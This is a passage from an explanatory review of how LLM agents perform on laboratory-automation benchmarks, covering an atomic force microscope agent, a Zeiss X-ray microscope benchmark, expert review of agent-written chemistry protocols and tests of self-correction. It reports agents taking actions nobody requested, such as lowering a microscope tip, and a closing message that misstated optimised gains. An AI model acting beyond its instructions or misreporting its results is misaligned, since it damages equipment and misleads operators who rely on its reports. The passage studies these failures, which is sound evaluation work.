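Later in 2025, Mandal and colleagues revised the preprint. They added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3, ran every task three times, and gave half a point for a partly correct answer. GPT-4o now scored 65%, Claude 46%, Llama 37% and GPT-3.5 33%. GPT-4o's score fell 15 points between the versions and GPT-3.5's fell 22, even though half points can only raise a score. Chance variation in one round of 100 tasks would explain perhaps eight points. The rest presumably comes from stricter marking or from changes to the tasks or the software. Because scores differ this much between versions, an AFMBench score is hard to interpret unless the version is named.

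All four models are now outdated, but the errors are still worth studying because some had less to do with the model than with how people had set up the agent.

### Sleepwalking

A user told AILA to "initiate the scanning process". GPT-4o, the model running AILA, set the scan parameters, brought the tip down to the surface and started the scan, then reported that all three actions had succeeded. AILA's standing instructions allowed it to approach the surface only if directed to, and a careless approach can ruin a tip. A human assistant might well have done the same, though, since this kind of microscope cannot scan with its tip in the air.

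In another case from the first preprint, a user asked for an image 100 nanometres square and the friction of the surface. GPT-4o took the image correctly but failed to analyse it. It then switched the microscope into lateral force mode and told the user to scan again. The switch made some physical sense, because these microscopes measure friction through lateral force, but it was unnecessary. The file the microscope saves after a scan already contains the friction data.

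Mandal and colleagues suggest that a sleepwalking agent acts from memory instead of following its instructions. More specifically, the model may have carried on with a familiar procedure. AILA's standing instructions include steps for capturing an image: set the parameters, approach if directed, scan. The unrequested actions follow these steps in both the scanning case and the later case where GPT-4o was asked only to change the cantilever type. Lothar Wondraczek, a co-author at the University of Jena, seems to see it similarly. According to Körner, in *The autonomous microscope*, Wondraczek wants automated laboratory work to do what the user intends and not whatever is usual.

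Sleepwalking was rare in the first preprint, where only three of GPT-4o's 100 tasks failed because the model did not follow instructions. At least two of those three failures involved actions nobody had requested. The revised preprint also mentions sleepwalking in other models. A few cases in a hundred are tolerable on a calibration grid with a cheap tip, but Mandal and colleagues point out that the same behavior would be dangerous in a laboratory with hazardous chemicals or high pressures.

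### Prompt wording and misreported results

For the revised preprint, Mandal and colleagues gave GPT-4o one of their harder experiments, with the prompt worded in five ways. The agent had to raise the force on the tip in steps, take an image at each step and plot the friction. It completed the whole experiment when the prompt was detailed or divided into numbered steps, but carried out the wrong experiment when the prompt was short.

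The remaining two prompts were almost identical to the detailed one. One left out the closing sentences that told the agent to write NEED HELP if it got stuck and to give a FINAL ANSWER, and the other had these phrases in lower case. With both prompts, the agent did only part of the work. The harness depends on these phrases to pass work between agents, so the changes to them probably caused the failures, rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

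The test also does not isolate the effect of wording, because the prompts specified different voltages as well. The short one specified steps of 0.4 volts from 0.2 to 1.2, a series that never lands on 1.2. Still, users do not know which phrases the harness depends on, so the result is the same for them.

Some errors in the logs are harder to detect than an experiment that stops halfway. In a demonstration on graphite, AILA's optimiser returned feedback gains of 177, 8,338 and 0.007. GPT-4o's closing message listed the optimised gains as 209, 6,623 and 0.011. The printed log is abridged and does not show why the values differ, but an operator who copied the gains from the message would have set the microscope wrongly. In another log, from the first preprint, a user asked for the maximum height of any object in an image, and the agent's final answer was about −1.5 micrometres. It had taken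 the highest raw reading without subtracting the level of the surrounding surface. A simple check on the sign would have caught this error, because an object's height cannot be negative.

### Knowing about microscopy and operating a microscope

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very well on materials science questions but scored 19 points lower than GPT-4o on AFMBench. Mandal and colleagues conclude that answering questions well does not predict operating a microscope well. They attribute Claude's low score to its choice of agents and tools. In its successful runs, Claude never called the agent that analyses images, and by the first preprint's count, 52 of the 100 tasks use that agent. This fault could account for most of its failures, so Claude may have operated the microscope itself quite well.

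Better questions may be more useful for predicting which tasks an agent will complete. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS in more than 25,000 runs across eight fields, including atomic force microscopy. Two of the AFMBench researchers took part in the study. The team wrote separate diagnostic questions about knowledge and reasoning for each field, then used the answers to predict which tasks the agents would complete. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation explained by their statistical model, the task and its scope for another 30.1%, and the choice between two kinds of harness for 1.5%.

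This contradicts AFMBench less directly than it seems to. The older comparison used general question sets, whereas these questions were written to match the tasks, and the percentages combine all eight fields. A laboratory could reasonably use questions about its own procedures to decide which model to try first.

General knowledge tests exist for newer models too. On *SPM-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about scanning probe microscopy, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.936 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.594. Given the experience with Claude 3.5, it would be rash to estimate failure rates on an instrument from such scores.

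### The Zeiss benchmark

An X-ray microscope rotates a sample in an X-ray beam, takes images from many angles and reconstructs the sample's interior in three dimensions. To run one, an agent has to centre the sample, choose the exposure and magnification, write these settings into a file called a recipe, and start the acquisition. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, built such agents for Zeiss microscopes. The agents can reach the microscope only through six MCP servers.

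The benchmark has 53 tests. Nineteen check a single instrument action, such as moving an axis, and 12 are long workflows that combine many actions. The rest include six start-to-finish jobs, calculations of the imaging geometry, and checks that old software faults have not returned. Johnson and Abshire recorded 1,949 runs across 105 configurations, each a combination of model, number of agents, retrieval settings and other options. The five models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1.

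The study's results have two limitations. The large sweeps ran on a simulator that accepts the same commands as the microscope, and only part of the work used real instruments. Configurations also averaged fewer than 19 runs each, and many were never run on most of the tests.

A run passed only if it met every condition set for that test. These conditions could include getting the right measurement, producing the right files, calling particular tools, and staying within limits on time and the number of calls.

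Almost every working configuration passed the tests of single actions, but most configurations failed several of the long workflows. This is partly because a single action needs only one ready-made tool and a few arguments, while a long workflow may require the agent to set up the instrument, take images, find the sample in them, calculate positions, write a recipe and shut down safely. Small chances of error at each step add up, as they do in a long qubit calibration. The strict scoring also makes longer workflows harder to pass, because they have more conditions to meet. The pattern is milder on AFMBench, where GPT-4o passed 92% of the documentation tasks and about 65% of the combined ones.

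The tests that nearly every configuration passes do not help a laboratory choose between configurations. They are useful after a software update, for checking that the X-ray source still responds and the axes still move.

An agent with no background documents did about as well on the 53 tests as the best configuration Johnson and Abshire found, probably because each MCP tool already comes with a description of what it does and when to use it. Other agents could retrieve procedures, notes on samples and records of earlier workflows, and they did so 49,109 times. Most of these documents had no strong connection with passing, and some referred to tools that no longer existed. Coscientist and AILA depended on their manuals much more, since they had to write instrument code themselves.

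### Predicting results on new tests

Johnson and Abshire wanted to know whether they could use the recorded runs to choose a configuration. They trained statistical models to predict from a configuration whether a run would pass, and measured the predictions by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing run received a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failing run. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

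A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.78 on held-out configurations when it could learn from other runs of the same tests. With whole tests held out and the label identifying each test removed, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.55, and logistic regression, a simpler model, did no better.

The random forest had mainly learned which tests were easy, and that alone can produce a high ROC-AUC. Suppose agents pass one test 95% of the time and another 10% of the time, with equal numbers of runs on each. A predictor given only the name of the test would have a ROC-AUC of 0.93, but it would be useless for choosing an agent.

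The 0.78 was therefore never good evidence that the configuration mattered, and the fall to 0.55 is also weaker evidence than it appears. On the new tests, the predictive models had no information about the task, not even whether it needed one tool or ten, and they had to rank runs of easy and hard tests together. Hardly any predictor could have done well. The result shows that an agent's settings alone did not predict which new runs would pass, not that the agents failed on new tests.

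A fairer trial would compare configurations within each new test. Johnson and Abshire suggest adding descriptions of the tasks to the model, such as the tools they require, their length and whether they involve image analysis. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think this would help. It included measured features of the task in a similar model, which picked the best arrangement of agents for 87% of held-out configurations. However, its tasks were of kinds such as web browsing and financial analysis, and none involved an instrument.

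### Physical measurements on a plastic cube

Johnson and Abshire also tested the agent on a real microscope, using five tasks from outside the benchmark. The sample was a 3D-printed plastic cube about 29 millimetres wide. They repeated each task three times and compared the results with known positions, caliper measurements and expert judgement.

| Task | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Set up the instrument and centre the sample | Five positions within set tolerances, such as 100 micrometres for the sideways position of the stage |
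| Measure the sample | 29 mm in each direction, within 1 or 2 mm |
| Choose the exposure | 5 seconds, within a quarter of a second |
| Write and run a recipe | The file exists and the agent starts the acquisition with the required tools |
| Count the defects wider than 1 mm | Exactly five |

This is good evidence of its kind because all of the conditions are independent checks except the recipe task, which an agent can pass with a poor image.

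Counting the defects was the least reliable step. The agent had to write new Python code on each run to separate the pores from the plastic, and the code varied. Moving the stage and calculating the magnification were more dependable because tested tools with the instrument's calibration built in did the arithmetic. Johnson and Abshire conclude that any calculation a laboratory repeats should become such a tool. Bad code was also the largest source of errors on the atomic force microscope, so the advice probably holds for more than one kind of instrument.

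Working from a single prompt, the same agent then scanned a series of ordinary samples. It completed the main steps on all of them, and the data were good enough for routine inspection, although copper parts caused streaks in some images.

### One agent or several

The two benchmarks led to different conclusions about how many agents to use. Mandal and colleagues write in the revised preprint that several agents "systematically outperform" a single one. Johnson and Abshire compared one, two and three agents on 15 tests. Pass rates were similar with one and two agents, but the single agent used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test. Adding a third agent brought no consistent improvement.

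In AFMBench, only GPT-4o of the four models clearly improved, by little more than one task in ten. The other three performed about the same either way, so "systematically" is too strong a word for the result.

GPT-4o might have gained because some of AILA's tools have similar names and descriptions, and dividing them between agents leaves each agent with fewer to confuse. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) partly supports this explanation, with evidence that an agent chooses worse when its options are similar, and that the number of options alone does not explain the decline. But it also reports that one agent with well-organised skills can perform nearly as well as several, with less text and less delay. A laboratory whose agent confuses two tools could start by renaming them.

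Differences in tools could therefore explain some of the disagreement. The Zeiss agents had a curated set of tools with descriptions of when to use each. Their two-agent version would not have benefited from dividing the tools, since a supervisor handed the work to a single worker. The three-agent version, with a supervisor, an instrument agent and an image agent, is closer to AILA, but it did not help consistently either.

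Scoring is another possible explanation. Runs with two agents often failed because they exceeded a limit on time or calls. Johnson and Abshire compare this to sleepwalking, though some of the extra calls may just come from passing messages. AFMBench's pass criteria included no such limits. Single agents often failed because they finished the task without calling the exact tool that the test expected. A laboratory that cares only about the final measurement would count many of those runs as successes, which would make the single agent look even better.

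Whether adding agents helps also depends on the models' ability, but the evidence is confusing. Kim and colleagues found across 260 configurations that additional agents tend to lower performance once a single agent gets more than about 45% of a task set right, and that tasks with many tools suffer from the overhead of coordinating several agents. This fits the Zeiss result, obtained with newer models and a large set of tools, but not AFMBench, where GPT-4o already scored 58% alone and was the only model to gain. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for weak models, as the smallest ones it tested consistently failed to benefit from more agents. Perhaps additional agents help only when a model is good enough to delegate but not so good that it doesn't need to.

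The Zeiss comparison may not have tested one of the strongest models fairly, because Claude Opus 4.5 had a software incompatibility with the multi-agent versions. Even so, the Zeiss study is the larger and more recent of the two, and a laboratory building an agent system now should probably start with a single agent. It can add a second if the first has a fault that dividing the work would fix.

### What a pass rate allows

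Johnson and Abshire recommend their benchmark for qualification, which means showing that a particular agent can do particular tasks on a particular instrument. Laboratories can also use it to find faults after an update and to compare two agents on the same work. None of these uses requires a theory to explain the pass rate. If an agent has centred a known sample correctly in many runs, a laboratory can let it centre similar samples.

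The permission covers only what the laboratory tested. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a changed tool is a reason to rerun the tests, as the two sets of AFMBench scores suggest. The number of repetitions also matters, because on the hardest chemical identification tasks in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% after four to six attempts.

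An agent's pass rate on a benchmark does not predict how it will do on tasks outside the benchmark, because it can get the right answer in a way that will not work next time. Ríos-García and colleagues found that on procedural tasks, the group that includes atomic force microscopy, agents obtained a result and then did not use it in 82% of the runs examined. This happened less often on open-ended tasks, even though agents scored lower on them. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, who worked on both this study and AFMBench, told Science News (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*) that agents are best suited to tasks "where we know exactly what we want".

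The practical answer is to test the agent on the new task itself, using a sample whose properties are already known, as the Zeiss team did with its cube. This takes instrument time, whereas experts can grade a written chemistry procedure before anyone runs it. A test can also miss faults that its designers did not think of. AFMBench, for example, sorts every failure into a wrong agent, a wrong tool, bad code or disregard of instructions. None of these categories covers a failure that Cheng and colleagues saw on the tunnelling microscope at Boston College, where newer models recognised that something was wrong but did not find the cause.

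## Expert review of the chemistry procedures agents write

Experts can judge a chemistry procedure by reading it, before anyone uses reagents or instrument time. They usually judge whether it is executable, meaning the laboratory could run it as written with the vessels, reagents and machines it has. A successful experiment needs both an executable procedure and a result that answers the question, so an agent that writes few executable procedures will run few successful experiments unless a person or the agent itself corrects them.

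### One protocol in four

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing large language model agents in a robotic chemistry laboratory*, gave agents callable functions, or skills, for using the workstations of an automated laboratory. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts judged 24.9% of the 607 protocols that the agents dispatched, or about 151, to be executable as written.

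If the 607 protocols were independent trials, chance would move this figure by only three or four percentage points either way. They probably weren't fully independent, since an agent that misunderstands a workstation is likely to misuse it repeatedly. Even so, most of the protocols were clearly unusable without changes.

Xu and colleagues cite the result as evidence that agents struggle to respect vessels, volumes and safety. Vessels and volumes can cause trouble because they depend on the whole procedure, not on any one step. Suppose a workstation accepts additions of up to 10 millilitres, and an agent calls it four times, each time adding 8 millilitres to the same 25-millilitre flask. Every call is within the limit, but the flask overflows on the fourth. A checker must track what each vessel holds to catch this. Safety can also depend on earlier steps. For example, a heating step that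 is harmless in an open vessel can be dangerous if an earlier step sealed it.

Whether a protocol can run also depends on what is in the laboratory that day. *ChemTriage* (2026), a paper on reviewing synthesis plans with language models, argues that a review has to include inspecting the current batch of each reagent, the available apparatus and the planned controls. If a reagent has lost some of its strength, the same volume contains less active material, so a plan that worked with an earlier bottle may not work with the current one.

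### A protocol without a beaker

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) adds an agent to the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software that schedules tasks on laboratory devices. The user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and the agent writes a protocol, which is a list of tasks with their settings and dependencies. EOS then checks that the devices exist, that the dependencies don't form a loop, and that values are within their permitted ranges. It returns all the errors together, and the agent revises the protocol until EOS accepts it or the agent runs out of steps.

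In one test, the agent had to set up a search for the mixture of four coloured liquids that best matched a target colour. The simulated laboratory had a robot arm, three stations that dispense and measure colours, and a cleaning station. A correct protocol had seven tasks, starting with fetching a beaker. In one of 35 trials, the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, left out fetching the beaker and went straight to mixing.

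EOS probably accepted the protocol, because the mixing station existed and the missing beaker would not have put a volume out of range or created a circular dependency. On a real bench, the station would have dispensed liquid where the beaker should have been, and the later tasks would have had nothing to move or measure.

A chemist would quickly spot this mistake and could fix it by adding one task. But if reviewers accept only protocols that can run as written, they must reject this one along with plans that are beyond repair. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how much work the repairs would take. Software could also catch this mistake if the description of the mixing task required a container to be at the station first.

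### Ten correct weighings

The same agent did better on a simpler job. Angelopoulos and colleagues described a platform for liquid-liquid extraction, which separates substances by shaking them between two liquids that don't mix. The platform had a robot arm, a balance with motorised doors, a liquid chromatograph and a mobile liquid handler. They added a centrifuge, a hot plate, a pH meter and a spectrometer as distractors, along with tasks that used them. They asked the agent to weigh one vial from a named slot.

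The agent wrote a correct protocol in all ten trials and never chose an irrelevant device. It took three reasoning steps and two tool calls each time, needed no corrections from EOS, and cost about 20 cents per protocol. With only ten trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

"Correct" also needs qualification. Angelopoulos and colleagues write elsewhere that the agent assumed in its extraction protocol that the balance did not need zeroing. If that assumption is wrong, the robot can carry out every step and still record the wrong mass. They call such protocols structurally valid but "semantically imprecise", which is hard to reconcile with a perfect score. A strict reviewer might have returned some or all of the ten with a question about the balance.

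### Why the results are so far apart

The obvious explanation is the length of the procedures, since each operation adds another chance of error. If the protocols in the stress test had 20 operations each, agents that got about 93% of operations right would have produced the 24.9%.

But the EOS agent could also write longer protocols. When Angelopoulos and colleagues asked for two colour mixes in parallel and a comparison of the results, the agent wrote the 14-task protocol correctly in all ten trials. Across all the colour-mixing prompts, it succeeded in 63 of 65 trials.

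Claude Opus 4.6 had more difficulty with a 15-task protocol for PurPOSE, a robotic platform at the University of British Columbia that purifies drug compounds by crystallisation. Its first attempt had nearly the right sequence, but it optimised only the yield, whereas the original also optimised purity and the removal of impurities. It also let the shaking speed vary, which should have stayed fixed. The variety of the steps probably matters more than their number, since the two colour mixes repeat much the same few tasks while the crystallisation protocol has three different phases.

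Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute these differences to the open-ended prompt, which is a reasonable explanation because the prompt did not specify what to optimise. The agent did ask questions when they gave it a tool for doing so. Its two shorter PurPOSE protocols matched the platform's source code, but that code has been public since 2023, so the model may have seen it in training.

The two laboratories' building blocks also differed. In EOS, the agent receives each task's units, permitted values and required devices before it starts. EOS's checks did little for weighing and colour mixing but led to an average of one round of corrections per attempt on the crystallisation protocol. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that language models inherit the engineering requirements of older automated laboratories and do not replace them. Someone still has to write down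 what each workstation can accept.

The weighing task also left out most of what makes chemistry difficult. It used one vessel and involved no liquid transfer or reaction, so an agent had little opportunity to make the volume and safety errors that Xu and colleagues describe.

Finally, the studies differed in who judged the protocols and by what standard. Experts judged whether the laboratory could execute Guo and colleagues' protocols. Angelopoulos and colleagues graded their own agent, counting its colour-mixing protocols as correct if they needed no changes in a simulated laboratory. The two results don't contradict each other. For a single routine operation with well-described equipment, the ten weighings are the better guide. A laboratory that wants an agent to plan a whole synthesis should expect a success rate closer to one protocol in four, at least until it has tested its own agent.

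### Repairing faulty protocols before they run

People write faulty procedures too, and an agent that follows one faithfully will carry out a bad experiment. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a system that screens a protocol before turning it into instructions for machines and people. One agent looks for suspicious passages and proposes the smallest change that would fix them. The system then compares the new version with the original to check that the change solves the problem and alters nothing else. If not, the protocol goes back for another revision, up to 12 times. If the available evidence does not show what the protocol's author meant, the system is supposed to leave the question for a person.

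To test the screening, Li and colleagues planted one error in each of 2,000 published biology protocols, with 500 protocols for each of four kinds of error. They also collected 259 cases of natural errors from protocols by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and recruited experts to find and correct them. LabCompiler ran on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a memory of advice distilled from 400 practice cases.

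With this memory, LabCompiler identified the correct type of error in 77.6% of the planted cases and 76.8% of the natural ones, and its repairs scored 54.0 and 55.5 out of 100. DeepSeek alone identified 50.8% of the planted errors and 43.6% of the natural ones, with repair scores of 35.9 and 39.5.

LabCompiler's repair score of 54 is an average of grades from two other language models, which Li and colleagues rescaled to 100. The models gave each repair two points if it was complete, one if it was partly right and none if it failed. The share of complete repairs could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if all the other repairs got one point, to 54%, if all the others got none.

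The table gives the results for the planted errors, with the best repair score that any of the competing models or coding agents achieved.

| Planted error | Example | Kind of error identified | LabCompiler's repair score | Best competing repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | No quenching before labelled cells are washed | 93.8% | 44.4 | 39.3 |
| Wrong value or reagent | Incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | 85.6% | 63.9 | 61.2 |
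| Steps that contradict each other | Samples and reagents prepared for different numbers | 66.8% | 72.4 | 57.4 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount of buffer" instead of 500 microlitres | 64.2% | 35.3 | 30.5 |

LabCompiler nearly always detected that a step was missing but often failed to restore it correctly. This makes sense, because a reader can notice a gap without knowing which reagent the step used or how long it lasted. Contradictions were the easiest to repair, probably because the rest of the protocol often shows which of the two steps is right.

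The low score for vague instructions is partly due to the scoring method. Once the figure of 500 microlitres is removed, the remaining text may not show what the volume should be, and the best response would be to ask. But the judges compared each repair with the original protocol and gave no points if the defect remained, so the scoring seems to penalise the caution that Li and colleagues built into the system. In a working laboratory, guessing instead of asking is the worse error. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that their agent's mistakes came mainly from making assumptions when it should have asked the scientist.

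Every protocol in the test contained an error, so the scores also don't measure how often LabCompiler would introduce an error into a correct protocol. A laboratory would need to know this before letting the system edit protocols without review.

Li and colleagues then tested the next stage, in which LabCompiler groups the steps into units, assigns each unit to one of 45 devices or to a person, and writes code for the devices. Of the units assigned to devices, 63.3% received code that passed the checks on the device and its resources, including a simulation where one was available. The best competing model, Claude Opus 5, reached 50.4%. These are shares of units, so they can't be compared directly with the stress test's share of whole protocols. At 63.3% per unit, a protocol with three automated units would pass only about 25% of the time if the units passed independently.

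### From an executable protocol to a successful experiment

Expert reviewers may disagree about a protocol that gives no stirring speed, because one may reject it while another assumes the laboratory's usual speed. They also miss errors. R&D World reports that an expert engineer working with AutoLabs, an agent that plans experiments for a chemistry robot, overlooked missing stir-rate commands and values assigned to the wrong plate. The researchers who scored AFMBench could at least check in the microscope's software whether an image existed, but reviewers of a written protocol have no such record to check.

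When most protocols are unworkable, missing their defects distorts the result more than wrongly rejecting good protocols does. Suppose the experts in the stress test mistakenly passed one in ten of the unworkable protocols and made no other errors. The true share of executable protocols would then be about 17%. If their only error was instead to reject one in ten of the executable protocols, the true share would be about 28%.

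A protocol can also run without errors and still ruin the measurement. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a checker for pipetting robots, gives several examples of such protocols that a vendor's simulator would accept. In a test that copies DNA, the robot needs a fresh tip before it fills the control well, which should contain no DNA. If it reuses the old tip, the control can turn positive, which makes the results from the other wells unreliable. In a series of dilutions, the robot has to mix each one before drawing from it to make the next, or all the later concentrations are wrong. A reviewer who knows the assay would notice mistakes like these, which a reviewer who only checks whether the robot can perform the steps would miss.

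Even a good reviewer can't see some failures by reading the code. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs for a robot arm that poured water from a beaker into two dishes. The programs ran, but none of the first three runs got both dishes within the allowed half gram of their targets. In the third run, the agent measured about 0.8 grams of water arriving after the command to stop. It saved a rule to stop that much earlier, and in the next two runs it filled both dishes correctly with a single pour each. Nobody could have found the 0.8 grams by reading the code, because it depended on how the water left the beaker.

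The same system later prepared two samples of a conductive gel in one four-hour run and met all eight criteria set for it, but one gel was 58% more conductive than the other. Xu and colleagues point out that both values lie within the published range for similar gels. That range, 0.01 to 2.2 siemens per metre, is so wide that a gel would be unlikely to fall outside it. It is more reassuring that a gel they made by hand matched the lower value, though this was only one gel. The agent showed that it could carry out the procedure, but more gels are needed to show whether the procedure gives a consistent material.

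Expert review can also be too pessimistic, because an agent may correct an error during the run that a reviewer would have rejected on paper. In the gel experiment, the robot dropped a lid, which the agent did not detect at first. The agent then detected from the camera images that the lid was missing from its dish, found it on the bench and picked it up again. Choosing a flask that is too small is harder to correct once the liquid has spilled.

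## Controlled tests of whether agents correct their own errors

Coscientist's repairs to its own code were isolated examples. Measuring self-correction requires a comparison, such as running the same tasks with and without the correcting step, or deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the agent finds. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly with written procedures or simulated robots.

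The systems in these tests look for errors in four ways: the model rereads its own plan, a second model checks the plan, an instrument checks each step, or a trained monitor watches the robot through cameras. Checking the plan can find a mistake before anything moves. Instruments and monitors can also find physical faults, but only once a step is under way.

### Rereading the plan

In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) built an agent that turns a chemist's request into a procedure for the Big Kahuna, a commercial machine that prepares samples in racks of vials. In long conversations the model sometimes lost track of its original instructions, so they added a review of the finished procedure.

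They tried two forms of review. Guided review checks seven specific points, such as whether the units are right and whether each heating step lasts long enough. Unguided review gives a model the instructions, the whole conversation and the procedure, and asks it to correct any errors. This repeats until the model finds no more errors, up to a maximum of five times.

The test covered five experiments, from a set of eight calibration samples to a timed reaction that needs two plates. Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 versions of the agent, which differed in their models, number of agents, calculation tools and type of review. Each version wrote each procedure ten times without human help. The researchers also wrote a correct procedure for each experiment by hand and scored the agent's version against it. The F1 score measures how well the steps match:

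F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the agent's steps that appear in the correct procedure, and *R* is the share of the correct procedure's steps that the agent included. The score for quantities is the root-mean-square error in the amount of each chemical in each vial, divided by the range of the correct amounts.

The headline results are a fall of over 85% in quantity errors on complex tasks and an F1 score above 0.89 on difficult syntheses, neither of which measures self-correction. Quantity errors fell because the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, instead of GPT-4o. The reduction averaged 75% for a single agent and 83% for a team, and reached 89% in one experiment. The F1 score reflects the combined effect of a team of agents, reasoning and review. The best version had an average F1 score of about 0.87 over all five experiments.

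The experiment with the largest reduction involved battery electrolytes. The request listed one ingredient, ethylene carbonate, as a 1% solution. GPT-4o treated the solution as the pure chemical, an error that would result in adding about a hundredth of the amount the recipe needs. The reasoning model read the request correctly, so it had no error to correct.

Guided review mainly improved the steps, while unguided review mainly improved the quantities. Agents with unguided review made smaller quantity errors than the basic agents, by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by over 50% in every other case. But the unguided reviewer always ran on o3-mini, so the GPT-4o agents had their work reviewed by a stronger model. The basic agents also lacked the calculation tools, which could explain some of the difference.

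The fairest comparison is among the agents that ran on o3-mini throughout, because they rarely used the tools and their reviewer was the same model. Their quantity errors also fell by more than half, which is decent evidence that a reasoning model can catch its own arithmetic mistakes. The absolute gain was small, though, because these agents' errors were small to begin with.

Rereading also can't supply information that the model never had. In the timed experiment, agents often left out settings such as shaker speeds, which Panapitiya and colleagues attribute to missing specifications in the prompt. For a team of agents that used o3-mini only to interpret the request, the F1 score on these settings was 0.49. Adding tools and guided review raised it to 0.57. When the team was instead shown procedures from three similar past experiments, without tools or review, the score rose to 0.63.

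Human help did not always improve the agent's procedures. When three data scientists and software engineers who knew little chemistry answered the agent's questions, its procedures for the simple and medium experiments were worse than when software told it to use its own judgement.

All of these scores come from comparing documents. Ordinary code can turn a finished procedure into a control file for the Big Kahuna, but Panapitiya and colleagues report no results from running the procedures on the machine. A procedure can also differ from the handwritten reference and still be correct. In one synthesis, the agents added water and ammonia last, while the reference added them first, and both orders are chemically valid. When the researchers changed the reference to match, the average correlation between the agents' order and the reference order rose from 0.61 to 0.93.

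### A second model as checker

GPT-4o and o3-mini are now outdated, and newer models make fewer errors when they translate a procedure. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model could find the remaining errors. They used 30 manuals for ELISA kits, which use antibodies to measure a substance in the small wells of a plate.

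One model rewrites the manual as a list of structured steps. Fixed code then expands each step into commands for the laboratory's robots, so that washing a plate four times becomes 34 commands. The second model compares the result with the original manual and looks for missing steps, wrong values and wrong order. If it finds an error, it describes the problem and suggests a correction, and the first model tries again. The system stops after three failed attempts.

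Choi and colleagues tested every combination of seven writer models and three checker models. Experts prepared the correct answers. The accuracy score is the share of values and commands that the system got right, minus a penalty for any it invented. The table gives the scores for six of the writers with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker.

| Writer | Accuracy before checking | Accuracy after checking |
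|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.931 | about 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | about 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.35 to 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.069 | about 0.13 |

The scores hardly changed when GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick was the checker, and some fell slightly after the first retry. GPT-5 was the most accurate writer, so being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model good at correcting others' work on it.

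Choi and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 and Llama approving translations too readily, but the pass rates they report don't fit this explanation very well. GPT-5 rejected many of the smaller models' translations at the first attempt, approving between 5% and 60%, and hardly any of the rejected ones passed later. It seems more likely that GPT-5 often detected a problem but gave feedback that the smaller models couldn't use. LabCompiler had a similar difficulty with missing steps, which it nearly always detected but often failed to restore.

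Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake with the weakest writer, GPT-4.1 nano. After retries, it approved about 40% of nano's translations, although the average accuracy across all of them was only about 0.13. Even if every rejected translation had scored zero, the approved ones would have averaged only about 0.33. The scoring requires exact matches, so some of the mismatches may be harmless, but probably not enough to account for the missing two thirds.

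The experiment can't establish the study's further conclusion that correction works when the feedback comes from a different model. When GPT-5 checked its own translations, there was almost nothing to correct, and no Claude model served as a writer, so the experiment didn't test how well Claude corrects itself. Success depended on which model did the checking, and GPT-5 failed to improve Llama's translations even though the two models come from different companies.

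Choi and colleagues then ran two procedures on real equipment, with GPT-5 as the writer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker. They report only cases that passed on the first attempt, so these runs did not test the correction loop on hardware.

One of these procedures measured the protein in five diluted batches of serum by comparing them with standards of 5 to 25 micrograms per millilitre. The results were between 2.2 and 4.5, all below the weakest standard, so the concentrations are extrapolations. An analyst would normally avoid this by diluting the samples less. The checker had compared the commands with the instructions before the run. The commands were correct, but the checker had no access to the results.

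### Checking each step with an instrument

LabApprentice, the robot system that poured water into two dishes, checks the agent's work during the experiment with ordinary laboratory instruments. Their readings, such as a weight from a balance, don't depend on how a model interprets the instructions. Xu and colleagues require the agent to log a claim after each experimental step, before it reads the instrument assigned to that step. The claim states what the agent believes happened and whether the step passed, failed or is uncertain. The agent then takes the reading and logs it with a verdict.

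The agent has to log each step before it sees the reading, because otherwise it could change its account of the step to match the number. If it logs that a dish has received 4 grams of water and the balance then reads 4.8 grams, the log contains a definite error at a known step.

The balance checks poured masses, and cameras read the hot plate's display and check for spills and missing lids. A potentiostat checks electrical properties by applying a voltage and measuring the current. After each run, a person uses the instrument records and the agent's checks to decide whether the run met its criteria.

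The pouring task shows how a reading can lead to a correction. The target was 4 grams per dish, or 3 grams in some runs. Each run had three criteria: the right mass in the first dish, the right mass in the second, and no spill. The first three runs each met two of them.

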